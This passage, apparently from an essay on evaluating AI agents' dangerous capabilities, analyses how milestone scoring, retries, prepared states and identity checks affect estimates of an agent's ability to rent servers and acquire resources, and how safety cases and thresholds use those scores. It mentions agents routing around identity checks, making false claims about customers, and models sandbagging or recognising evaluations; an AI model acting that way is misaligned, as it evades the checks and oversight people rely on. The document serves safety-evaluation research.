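The largest relative error was on the task that agents found hardest, which required them to modify a program, run it and modify it again. The milestone method estimated a success rate of 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, but the agent succeeded in 3% of complete runs. This is a single task with three successes, but the milestone method is meant for tasks where agents rarely succeed.

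The bias arises because an agent can reach the right answer by an unexpected route, such as doing the steps in a different order, skipping one or solving the problem another way. A complete run counts that success, but the product of milestone rates doesn't. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the bias to be worse in complex real-world work.

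An agent trying to rent a server might find a free trial that asks only for an email address and never reach the milestone "order placed". The term r doesn't cover this case, because it describes an agent that looks elsewhere after a refusal, and this agent never met the check. If the example agent succeeded this way in a fifth of the runs that the formula counts as failures, its real success rate could be as high as 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.704, which is above the supposed upper limit of 0.63.

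Evaluators can reduce the bias if they define milestones by what the agent has, such as "can log in to a rented machine", instead of how it got there. They can also run some complete attempts in an environment with several simulated sellers and grade only whether the agent ends up with a server. If the success rate in those runs is higher than the product of the success rates for each step, the agent is using a route that the milestones leave out.

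### Scoring a person's help

If an agent fails every run at some milestone, the estimated product is zero, however good the agent is at everything else. To avoid this, Phuong and colleagues let an expert help and lowered the score according to how much help the agent needed.

At each step, the model proposes several possible next actions, and a program sorts them by how probable they are under the model. The expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the evaluator multiplies the score by

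1 / (i × (i + 1))

This factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list, the factors sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for each position. The expert's choice of the i-th action then conveys log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is one bit for the first action.

But the score halves at each step even when the agent needs no help. An agent whose first proposal is right at each of ten easy steps scores 1/1,024, although it might succeed every time by itself. The factor at an easy step should be close to 1, because almost anything the agent did there would make progress.

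Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with three expert-guided runs per task and 16 proposals at every step. It underestimated the success rate on all ten. In one baseline task, the agent had only to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the method estimated 0.4%. The method gave a higher estimate, 0.8%, for the program-modifying task, which the agent completed only 3% of the time.

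They argue that no better conversion formula would fix this. An evaluator could keep adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a line of text. Each step would add at least one bit to the score but leave the real success rate almost unchanged. Eventually the easy task would have the same score as a hard one, and any formula would give both tasks the same success rate even though their real rates differ.

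The method fits an identity check even less well. The expert chooses among the agent's own proposals, and none of them can contain a legal identity. Suppose the agent's first proposal is to ask a person to complete the check. The expert picks it and the score halves, but the application is still incomplete. The person then supplies a passport, which was not among the proposals and so has no number i. It would be more informative to report how often the agent asked for help, what it asked for and what the person provided.

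### From one attempt to many

A conditional score describes a single run, but an agent that fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. A success rate that looks negligible in a ten-run test can therefore matter a lot over a month.

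Evaluators can estimate this chance directly if they have enough runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimator. If c of N attempts succeeded, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 minus the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten runs, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate for five attempts is 50%. The estimator works only when k is no larger than N. To estimate the chance for 100 attempts from ten runs, an evaluator has to use the formula above and assume that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists independence among the assumptions of its reliability model.

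Independence is as doubtful for repeated attempts at an identity check as it is for many copies of one agent, because one cause can be behind every refusal. The average success rate doesn't show whether this is happening. Here are three situations in which the average is 2%:

| How the 2% arises | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt independently has a 2% chance | 87% |
| In a fifth of cases each attempt has a 10% chance, otherwise none | 20% |
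| In 2% of cases every attempt succeeds, otherwise none | 2% |

A "case" here is a campaign of attempts under one set of conditions, such as the same provider and applicant. An evaluator who makes one attempt in each of many campaigns would see 2% in all three situations. Repeating attempts within a campaign would distinguish the three situations.

Agents' failures cluster in practice. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests and let each model attempt every chain eight times. With one attempt per chain, models completed between 39% and 67% of the chains on average, depending on the model. If those rates had applied equally and independently to every chain, each model would have completed at least 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. Instead, the models completed 60% to 84%, and 19 chains were never completed by any model. When two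 models both failed in a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent.

Those chains involved code, so the percentages aren't evidence about banks. A lucky attempt might solve a difficult coding request, but a missing identity seems more likely to stop every attempt. Retries probably help most with the other steps, and with finding a seller that doesn't run the check.

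### What a failed attempt erases

The effect of repeated attempts also depends on what the agent keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* for tests in which the agent fails every run. They used a published record of a four-milestone task in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs from a prepared state at each milestone. They then asked how many attempts (each a single try at one milestone) such an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

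If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports a bound of 1% on the risk over 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has reached, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts.

An agent that succeeds 8.8% of the time would fail forty times in a row in 2.5% of tests, so that success rate is still just plausible after forty straight failures. If failures reset the agent, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.00006, from any given starting point. A series of 169 attempts has 166 such starting points, so the total risk is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes will do, however many failures come between them. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four, and the risk is already 0.8% after ten attempts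 and above 1% after eleven.

When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk from an agent that starts over each time. If the agent keeps its progress, doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about 16, because the agent gets twice as many tries at each of the four milestones.

The size of the gap varies a lot with the design of the test:

| Test record | Attempts allowed if failures reset | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
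|---|---|---|
| 3 milestones, 10 failures at each | 8 | 4 |
| 4 milestones, 10 failures at each | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 20 failures at each | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 milestones, 10 failures at each | 222,455 | 31 |

Evaluators should be suspicious of the figure of 222,455. Dividing a task into more milestones makes the reset calculation look far more reassuring, even though the agent has still failed only ten times at each step. The figure holds only if every failure erases all the agent's progress.

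Once an agent has a verified account, it can fail to start a machine and try again later without repeating the identity check, which is the difficult step. If the account is banned, the agent has to pass the check again before it can continue.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance on each try of getting a verified account, perhaps because it has to find a willing person. Once it has an account, each try at getting a server running also has a 5% chance of success. The agent gets a server running within 20 total attempts about 26% of the time if it keeps the account after a failed try, but about 4% of the time if it loses the account with each failure.

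Real services fall between these extremes. A provider might tolerate three failed payments and then close the account. A ban can also be worse than a reset if the provider refuses the same person next time. But an agent that loses its account may keep its notes about which machine to order. For each milestone, evaluators should state what the agent would lose by failing in the threat model. A test that restores the saved account after every run doesn't measure this loss.

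The guarantees also depend on assumptions that could easily fail when a step involves an identity check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, so the figure would be invalid if the agent could use a seller that doesn't check identity. They also assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. This could be false if the agent learns from each refusal.

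A shared cause could do the same. Suppose conditions make every attempt succeed in one campaign out of ten and fail in the other nine. An evaluator who tests two milestones in separate campaigns would measure 10% at each and expect the agent to pass both in two attempts 1% of the time. The true figure within a single campaign is 10%, because the same conditions help with both milestones. A shared cause can thus make the 87% for repeated attempts too high and the product for successive milestones too low.

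### Whether prepared states resemble real ones

This approach relies on b being the same from a prepared state as in a real attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require only that the prepared states don't understate the agent's chances. They call this the "transport assumption" and note that the test itself doesn't check it.

Some evidence suggests that separately measured parts can be combined. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) tested two versions of a model in a text simulation of household chores. One was trained to imitate examples, and the other, stronger version was trained further by reinforcement learning. After one version had worked to within two actions of success, each version tried to finish from an identical copy of that state. Using the stronger version to finish helped more when it had also done the early steps, mainly because it got that far more often. Rates measured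 separately, with the finishing rates taken from a different set of rooms, predicted an extra benefit of 20.7 percentage points, and the observed figure was 24.2. This is encouraging, although the 95% interval for the difference was wide, from −7.2 to 14.2 points.

The same experiment suggests that who prepares the state can matter. The weaker version finished 58.6% of the states that the stronger one had reached, but only 43.8% of those it had reached itself. The stronger version finished 96.0% of its own states and 93.8% of the weaker version's. The weaker version had reached only 16 states, so the gap between its two rates could be due to chance. Still, an evaluator who starts a weak agent from a skilled engineer's tidy setup may overstate how well the agent would do from its own.

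Agents can do much worse when they start from a messy state. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents programming tasks from a clean start and from the state left by another agent that had wrongly declared the work finished, with identical instructions and tests. On one of the two sets of tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower from the inherited state, and the ranking of the agents changed. The agents usually accepted the inherited work and left its faults in place. This comparison is harsher than most, because Li and colleagues selected only states in which the earlier attempt had failed. But an agent that has spent hours trying to rent a server might well have left behind a wrong billing setting or a half-configured machine, and a prepared state would contain neither.

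The written history matters as well as the state of the machine. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) had stronger models take over from weaker ones partway through a task, with the full record of the weaker model's work. The stronger model recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. It did better without the record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own past mistakes, when still visible in its history, made further mistakes more likely. That may be less of a concern now, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering.

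The software tests by Peng and colleagues contain a more direct comparison. In 7.8% of the trials from the opening screen, or about 43, the agent reached the intended starting point by itself. It finished none of those trials, but it finished about 28% of the trials that began from a correctly restored state. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. With a second agent program, the finishing rate was higher from restored states for three of four models and slightly lower for the fourth.

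Most of this evidence suggests that prepared states make the agent look more capable than it is, which is the cautious direction to err in a test of dangerous abilities. But they can also make it look less capable. An agent that starts mid-task may not know why somebody chose this provider or where the login details are, and may waste its run finding out.

For most milestones, an evaluator can check a prepared state by comparing it with states the agent reached unaided. But an honest agent working alone never gets past an identity check, so there is no such state to compare with. The best option is probably to let the agent work up to the check, save everything at that point, including its notes and mistakes, and change the status of its application to "approved". The agent then continues from its own work, and only the approval is made up.

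## Which claims of absence or presence each score supports

If an agent still can't get a server running after the evaluator has approved its application, the identity check isn't the reason, so the failure is fairly good evidence that the agent lacks an ability the task requires. A failure at the check itself is much weaker evidence, although both runs score zero.

### Easy tests for absence, hard tests for presence

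To claim that an agent lacks an ability, an evaluator needs a test at least as easy as the real task, because an agent that fails such a test would presumably fail the real task too. Claiming that the agent has the ability requires a test at least as hard as the real task, since an agent that passes an easier one might still fail in reality.

Two works on AI testing seem to disagree about whether success or failure is more informative. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats success as the firm result. A completed task shows that the system can do at least that much, though the limit of its ability remains unknown. The essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues nearly the opposite, that a model that fails is probably safe, while one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. The essay is right about the tests it discusses, which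 are easier than the real task, such as laboratory exercises that stand in for making a biological weapon. Success on those tests shows only that the model can do the exercise.

Easy tests stop being useful for claims of absence once models pass them. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a bound. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But that judgment also drew on past trends and information from Anthropic, and METR wanted more time and tests before stating it with confidence.

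For the server-rental task, the real success rate is a × [g + (1 − g) × r] × b, where the bracketed term is between g and 1. Granting an account at the check sets that term to 1, so the resulting score is an upper bound on the real rate, apart from sampling error and routes the formula leaves out.

Hard failure replaces the bracketed term with g, its smallest possible value, so the score is a lower bound. For an honest agent, the score means that the agent succeeds at least 0% of the time, which is true of every agent. A reader who mistakes the zero for an upper bound will wrongly conclude that the agent never succeeds.

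A mock verifier's score is an upper bound only if m is at least the bracketed term. A strict mock that approves 30% of applications, which an evaluator might choose for realism, therefore understates the risk from an honest agent with r = 0.5, because that agent would do better elsewhere.

### What each of the eight results licenses

| Scoring option | If the agent succeeds | If the agent fails |
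|---|---|---|
| Hard failure, real check | It can get a server past this check, by whatever means the log shows. An honest agent working alone never produces this result. | If it stopped at the check, almost nothing about its skills. If it stopped earlier, some evidence that it lacks the earlier skills. |
| Mock verifier | It can do the other steps and satisfy this mock. It can pass real checks only if the mock is at least as hard as they are. | Evidence of absence only if the mock is at least as easy as the agent's best real route, and the mock works properly. |
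| Granted credentials | It can get a server if somebody lends it an account. | Strong evidence of absence, with or without a lender, provided the login worked. |
| Conditional score | It can do the steps tested, from the state the evaluator prepared. | It probably can't do those steps. This rules out the whole task only if every route needs them. |

If an agent succeeds under hard failure, the evaluator should check the logs. Either the agent made a false claim about who the customer was, a person helped it, or the grader has a bug. A false claim would be a serious finding about the agent's conduct as well as its ability.

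"Strong evidence" in the row for granted credentials also depends on the number of runs, since ten failures in ten runs rule out only success rates above about 26%. But failures with a working account do support a claim of absence, because an agent that can't get a server with an account is unlikely to do better without one.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The model cannot acquire computing power" could mean that the agent can't obtain a server unaided today, that it lacks the underlying skills, or that it couldn't obtain a server even with one human helper. A weaker agent might complete the early steps as often as the example agent (a = 0.9) but the later steps only 2% of the time (b = 0.02). Neither agent makes false claims or passes the identity check alone.

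| Claim | Test that answers it | Example agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't get a server unaided today | Complete runs that continue after a refusal, with other sellers available | True if r = 0. False if r = 0.5, when it succeeds in 31.5% of runs. | Nearly true, since it succeeds in at most 1.8% of runs |
| It lacks the underlying skills | Conditional scores before and after the check | False | True of the later steps |
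| It couldn't do so with a helper who completes the check | Granted credentials at the check, or a person on request | False, since it succeeds in 63% of runs | Nearly true, at 1.8% |

Hard failure gives both agents a zero. All three claims are close to the truth for the weaker agent, but two are badly wrong for the example agent, and the accuracy of the other depends on r.

None of the four scoring options directly tests the unaided claim, because none measures r. Hard failure supports the claim only alongside a separate argument that every route includes an identity check the agent can't pass. Repeated failure with a granted account supports it indirectly, by showing that the agent would have failed even if it had passed the identity check.

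If an agent can't get a server with a helper, it can't get one alone, unless the helper gets in the way. But an agent that can't get one alone may still get one with a helper, and careless summaries are most likely to go wrong by overlooking this. Even an agent that fails every technical step could end up with a server if the helper is an engineer who does those steps. A claim about what an agent can do with a helper therefore has to state what the helper does besides completing the identity check.

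The unaided claim is also the least relevant to misuse, because a hostile user usually has a real identity and can supply it when the agent needs one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers must show what a system "cannot be made to do", including by hostile users in conditions that the evaluation didn't cover.

### Inability arguments

AI developers use claims of absence in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for cyberattacks.

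Their template relies on an inability argument, which claims that a system cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish this from a control argument, which claims that the system cannot do it given the existing safeguards, and from a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the system could do it but consistently won't.

The template starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one of them, AI helps a technical person with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could. The evaluator then picks proxy tasks, here a set of security puzzles, and measures how well people at each level do on them. If the untrained person can't match the apprentice's score with the system's help,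 the evaluator concludes that this risk model is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", the ways each step might be wrong.

They advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't manage the simplest route to harm is unlikely to manage a more sophisticated one. For computing power, the simplest scenario is an agent whose user lends it an account. A hard-failure test uses a much harder scenario, in which the agent acts alone and the company checks everyone's identity, so failing it is not evidence that the agent would fail in the simplest one.

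*Safety Cases* (2024) sets conditions that fit identity checks even less well. An inability argument should hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it. The model should also fail the proxy tasks after it has been fine-tuned (trained further) for them, for example on human demonstrations.

Suppose a developer chose "pass an identity check honestly" as a proxy task. Fine-tuning can't give a model a legal identity, so every model would meet the fine-tuning condition, even one that could do all the other steps perfectly. But publishing the model would give it to people who do have legal identities, which would immediately remove the supposed inability. The task would also be useless as a warning. Goemans and colleagues want a score to distinguish levels of performance that matter in the real world, but every honest agent, present or future, would score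 zero on this task.

### When failing one step rules out the whole

Inability arguments often rest on a single component. To do the whole task the agent must do step S, it can't do S, and so it can't do the whole task. This is valid if S really is necessary, and a little arithmetic shows what happens when it isn't. Every successful run either includes S or avoids it, so

P(success) ≤ P(agent completes S) + P(success without S)

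Showing that the agent can't do S removes the first term but doesn't change the second. If S is passing an identity check and r = 0.5, the second term is 0.315 for the example agent. If S is ending up with a machine that answers requests, the second term is zero, because S is then the goal of the task.

A state that every route must reach is therefore a better test of inability than an obstacle on one route, but it needs careful wording. For example, an agent could pay for a managed service that configures the machine, so "the agent configures the machine itself" is not a necessary step.

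The failure also has to be due to the agent, not the test. If the scaffolding program gives the agent no way to upload a file, for example, every agent fails. Goemans and colleagues call the general problem under-elicitation, meaning that the evaluator hasn't brought out what the system can do. For the most demanding risk models, they recommend improving the prompts, tools and training until no spurious failures remain and further effort brings little gain.

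They treat deliberate underperformance as a separate possibility, which they thought very unlikely for the models of 2024. That judgement is less reassuring now that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Refusals, such as one in METR's 2023 pilot, are harder to classify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists training a model to refuse as an intrinsic limit, alongside systems that can't cause serious harm however somebody modifies or uses them. This seems wrong for resource acquisition. Declining to open an account shows an agent's willingness rather than its ability, and somebody with access to the weights may be able to train the refusal away. Goemans and colleagues' category of trustworthiness fits better.

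An evaluator can't cite a failed identity check as a missing skill when arguing that an agent is unable to acquire resources, even if every run ended at that check. Some routes may not require the check, and failing it reflects the agent's legal status rather than its skill.

### How much a current verdict rests on inability

Published judgments of AI risk still rely heavily on models having limited capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and later ones concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

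In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

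The same safeguards around a much more capable model would presumably not have earned the same verdict. The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review isn't about identity checks, and it doesn't show that anyone has mistaken a failed check for a missing skill. But if limited capability is the main reason for calling a risk low, an error in measuring capability affects the verdict almost directly, with little else to catch it.

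Evidence that a model lacks an ability can come from outside the main report. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. That evidence included METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A similar argument about self-funding agents would be weaker, because anyone who runs one illegally has good reason to keep quiet.

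METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which is similar to giving a zero for a step the agent never reached.

Claims of inability also expire quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have more than doubled since mid-July. Renting and running a server is mostly software work, so a low value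 of b from July may be badly out of date.

### Claiming the check as a barrier

A defender of hard failure can fairly reply that a failure has the same effect on the outside world whatever its cause. A bank that turns agents away does lower the risk, however the failure is classified in a safety case, and the reduction can be large. If r = 0.5, identity checks halve the example agent's success rate, from 63% to 31.5%. If r = 0.05, they cut it by 95%.

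An evaluator can estimate the check's effect by testing the agent in the same simulated market with and without an account granted at the check. Dividing the success rate without the granted account by the rate with it gives the bracketed term in the formula, assuming the later steps are equally hard on both routes. This ratio is the share of otherwise successful runs that get past or around the check, and it describes the barrier much better than a score of zero does.

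A claim of absence based on the model's inability stops being true when the model improves, which the developer can look for by rerunning the test. If the claim instead depends on an identity check, it can stop being true without any change in the model, because a seller drops the check or a person lends the agent an account. A bank runs its check for its own legal reasons and won't think to tell an AI company about a new procedure.

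The nearest category is therefore a control argument. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a researcher describes this as the claim that an AI can't do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". In an identity check, however, a bank does the monitoring, and it is looking mostly for money launderers.

*A Structured Approach* gives a useful pattern for the wording. Its example admits that a system is capable of serious harm, claims that restrictions stop the system from using that capability, and then states what has to remain true, such as that nobody steals the weights. A barrier claim about identity checks could follow the same order:

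1. What the agent can do once the check is out of the way.
2. How often it succeeds with the check in place, and which sellers the test included.
3. Who runs the checks, and what would make them stop working.
4. When the evaluator last confirmed all this, and when somebody will confirm it again.

With invented figures, the result might read: "The agent got a server running in 63 of 100 runs when given a verified account, and in 3 of 100 runs without one. The runs without an account used a simulated market of twelve sellers, eleven of which check identity. The difference depends on those sellers keeping their checks and on nobody lending the agent an account. The list of sellers was correct on 1 December 2026."

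This claim is longer than "the model cannot acquire computing power", but other people can test it. They could repeat the 100 runs, or discover that four of the eleven sellers no longer ask for identification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify or falsify. If a user is willing to lend the agent an account, the barrier claim offers no reassurance, and the relevant figure is 63 in 100.

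## How the choice moves a verdict against a threshold

A capability threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, so the choice of scoring rule can determine whether a developer has to add safeguards. In an invented example, an evaluator gives an agent ten equally weighted tasks and treats an average success rate of 50% or more as crossing the threshold. Six tasks involve no identity check, and the agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on each. The other four, such as renting a server, are identity-gated.

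| Treatment of the four gated tasks | Success rate on them | Score for the suite | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard failure | 0% | 48% | Below |
| Mock verifier | 40% | 64% | Above |
| Granted credentials | 70% | 76% | Above |
| Dropped from the suite | Not counted | 80% | Above |

The first three scores come from one formula, where v is the success rate on the gated tasks:

suite score = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × v = 0.48 + 0.4v

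The score reaches 50% when v is only 0.05, so even a very strict mock could reverse the hard-failure verdict.

Dropping the gated tasks is a crude form of conditional scoring that assumes the agent would do as well on them as on the others. When given accounts, the agent did worse on the gated tasks, so 80% is more than it could score on the full suite even with help.

For an honest agent working alone, the real score depends on r, the chance that a refused agent finds another seller that doesn't check identity. If using that seller is otherwise equally hard, the score is 0.48 + 0.28r, so the verdict "below the 50% threshold" is correct only if r is less than about 7%.

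The verdict also depends on how many tasks are gated. If three tasks were gated instead of four, hard failure would give the same agent 56%, which is above the threshold. If six were gated, no honest agent could score above 40% under hard failure.

### Other ways to combine the tasks

Averaging is only one way to turn ten results into a verdict. The table applies five rules to the same agent. The third and fourth rows assume the runs are independent.

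| Rule | Hard failure | Mock verifier | Granted credentials | Gated tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 48% | 64% | 76% | 80% |
| Tasks the agent completes in at least half its runs | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Chance of completing every task, with one run of each | 0% | 0.7% | 6% | 26% |
| Average if the better of two attempts counts | 58% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
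| Geometric mean | 0% | 61% | 76% | 80% |

A rule that the agent must pass every task could mean that it must complete each one in at least half its runs. The agent then passes with granted credentials or without the gated tasks, and fails under the other two options. The rule could also mean that the agent must complete every task in a single pass through the suite, and its chance of doing that is below 50% under all four options. With hard failure, an honest agent fails both versions of the rule however capable it becomes, even if only one task in 100 is gated.

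Two evaluators who both use hard failure can also disagree. One averages the success rates and gets 48%. The other counts the tasks the agent usually completes, gets six out of ten, and finds that the agent has crossed the threshold.

Counting the best of several attempts has a similar effect. A second attempt increases the success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 96%, which raises the hard-failure score to 58%. More attempts can't raise that score above 60%, because the gated tasks always score zero. The gain is smaller if both attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

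Developers have sometimes counted attempts differently. In notes on its past policies, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which keeps the best of several answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' reporting, records some results as pass@5, which counts at least one success in five attempts as a pass.

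A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) used one for a benchmark of self-replication, in which task scores also reward speed, stealth and staying within a computing budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored only 7.58 out of 100, because two of its task scores were close to zero. GPT-5 passed two tasks and scored 32.52. GPT-5 would therefore exceed a threshold set between these two scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall below it despite passing every task.

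Raizada and colleagues left out the tasks of acquiring money and computing power because these were too complex to simulate. This is another way of dropping the gated tasks, and a reader who sees only the final score won't notice that they are missing.

### Thresholds in force in late 2026

The 50% threshold in the example has a precedent in Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, which defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. Defining an ability as a score is risky, because a model that fails for an irrelevant reason then lacks the ability by definition. Anthropic later called the tasks placeholders, and had replaced them by October 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements common to twelve companies' policies.

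None of the three largest American developers now appears to have a firm threshold for replication or resource acquisition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It relies on periodic Risk Reports, in which it has to make the argument case by case.

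OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer. Its Autonomous Replication and Adaptation category includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources to maintain and scale its operations. But this is only a Research Category, with no High or Critical level at which OpenAI would have to add safeguards. OpenAI considers the threat models too immature, and lists making this a tracked category as its response. To be tracked, a category must be measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. A hard-failure test would not meet that condition, since its score for the gated tasks stays at zero even as the agent's other skills improve.

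OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has three tiers for loss of control. An example in the highest tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from those for AI self-improvement, and sets no score for the example. It is unclear whether a bank's routine identity check counts as an "active countermeasure". If it does, a test that gives the agent an account leaves out part of what the tier describes.

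Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. It has no separate level for replication or for acquiring resources.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, but its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The code lists the capability to self-replicate as a possible source of systemic risk, and self-replication and power-seeking as possible causes of loss of control. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, so the code's list of risks doesn't set a threshold score for agents.

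The five texts differ on human help and simulated services, but none gives a rule for identity checks in the parts on capabilities and testing:

| Text | Human help | Simulated services | Scoring of identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Weapons thresholds assume human users. The misalignment threshold doesn't mention an outside helper. | Silent | Silent in the thresholds and the requirements for Risk Reports |
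| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Replication counts whether a person instructs the model or it acts on its own initiative. What a helper may supply is not specified. | Allows proxy tests, without rules for simulated services | Silent in the categories and testing rules |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The highest loss-of-control tier describes autonomous operation. No rule on helpers. | Allows proxy tests, without rules for simulated services | Silent in the risk tiers and testing rules |
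| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Misuse levels assume human actors. The stealth level doesn't mention a helper. | Silent | Silent in the capability levels and testing rules |
| European Commission, code of practice | Tests must match what relevant misusers could get from the model. | Developers may show that a test is realistic by documenting how it differs from the real world. | Silent in the appendices on risks and evaluations |

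The code's requirement about misusers supports giving the agent an account when the threat model includes a criminal, who can usually supply one. Its realism provision would cover a mock verifier if the developer describes how the mock differs from a real service.

A hard-failure score could also lead a developer to wrongly skip independent external evaluation. Another provision of the code allows a developer to skip it if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If a benchmark fails every agent at an identity check, both models score zero on it, even if the new one is much better at everything else. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities that would materially increase the risk, which makes this mistake less likely if someone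 has looked for such a difference.

OpenAI and Google do set levels in advance for tests in other areas. OpenAI calls its levels "indicative thresholds", and its Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed the real threshold. Such a group could discount four zeros caused by an identity check, but only if the report shows them separately instead of giving only "48%".

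### When the score is close to the threshold

Sampling error could change the hard-failure verdict. With ten runs of each task, the example agent's score of 48% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points (42% to 54%). All the error comes from the ordinary tasks, because the gated tasks score zero every time. Chance alone would raise the score to 50% or more in about a third of such tests.

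In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that scores 24.9% against a 25% threshold is harmless while one that scores 25.1% is risky. They argue that a single number can't settle such close calls and recommend comparing the threshold with a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand.

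OpenAI has handled such cases cautiously, treating models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

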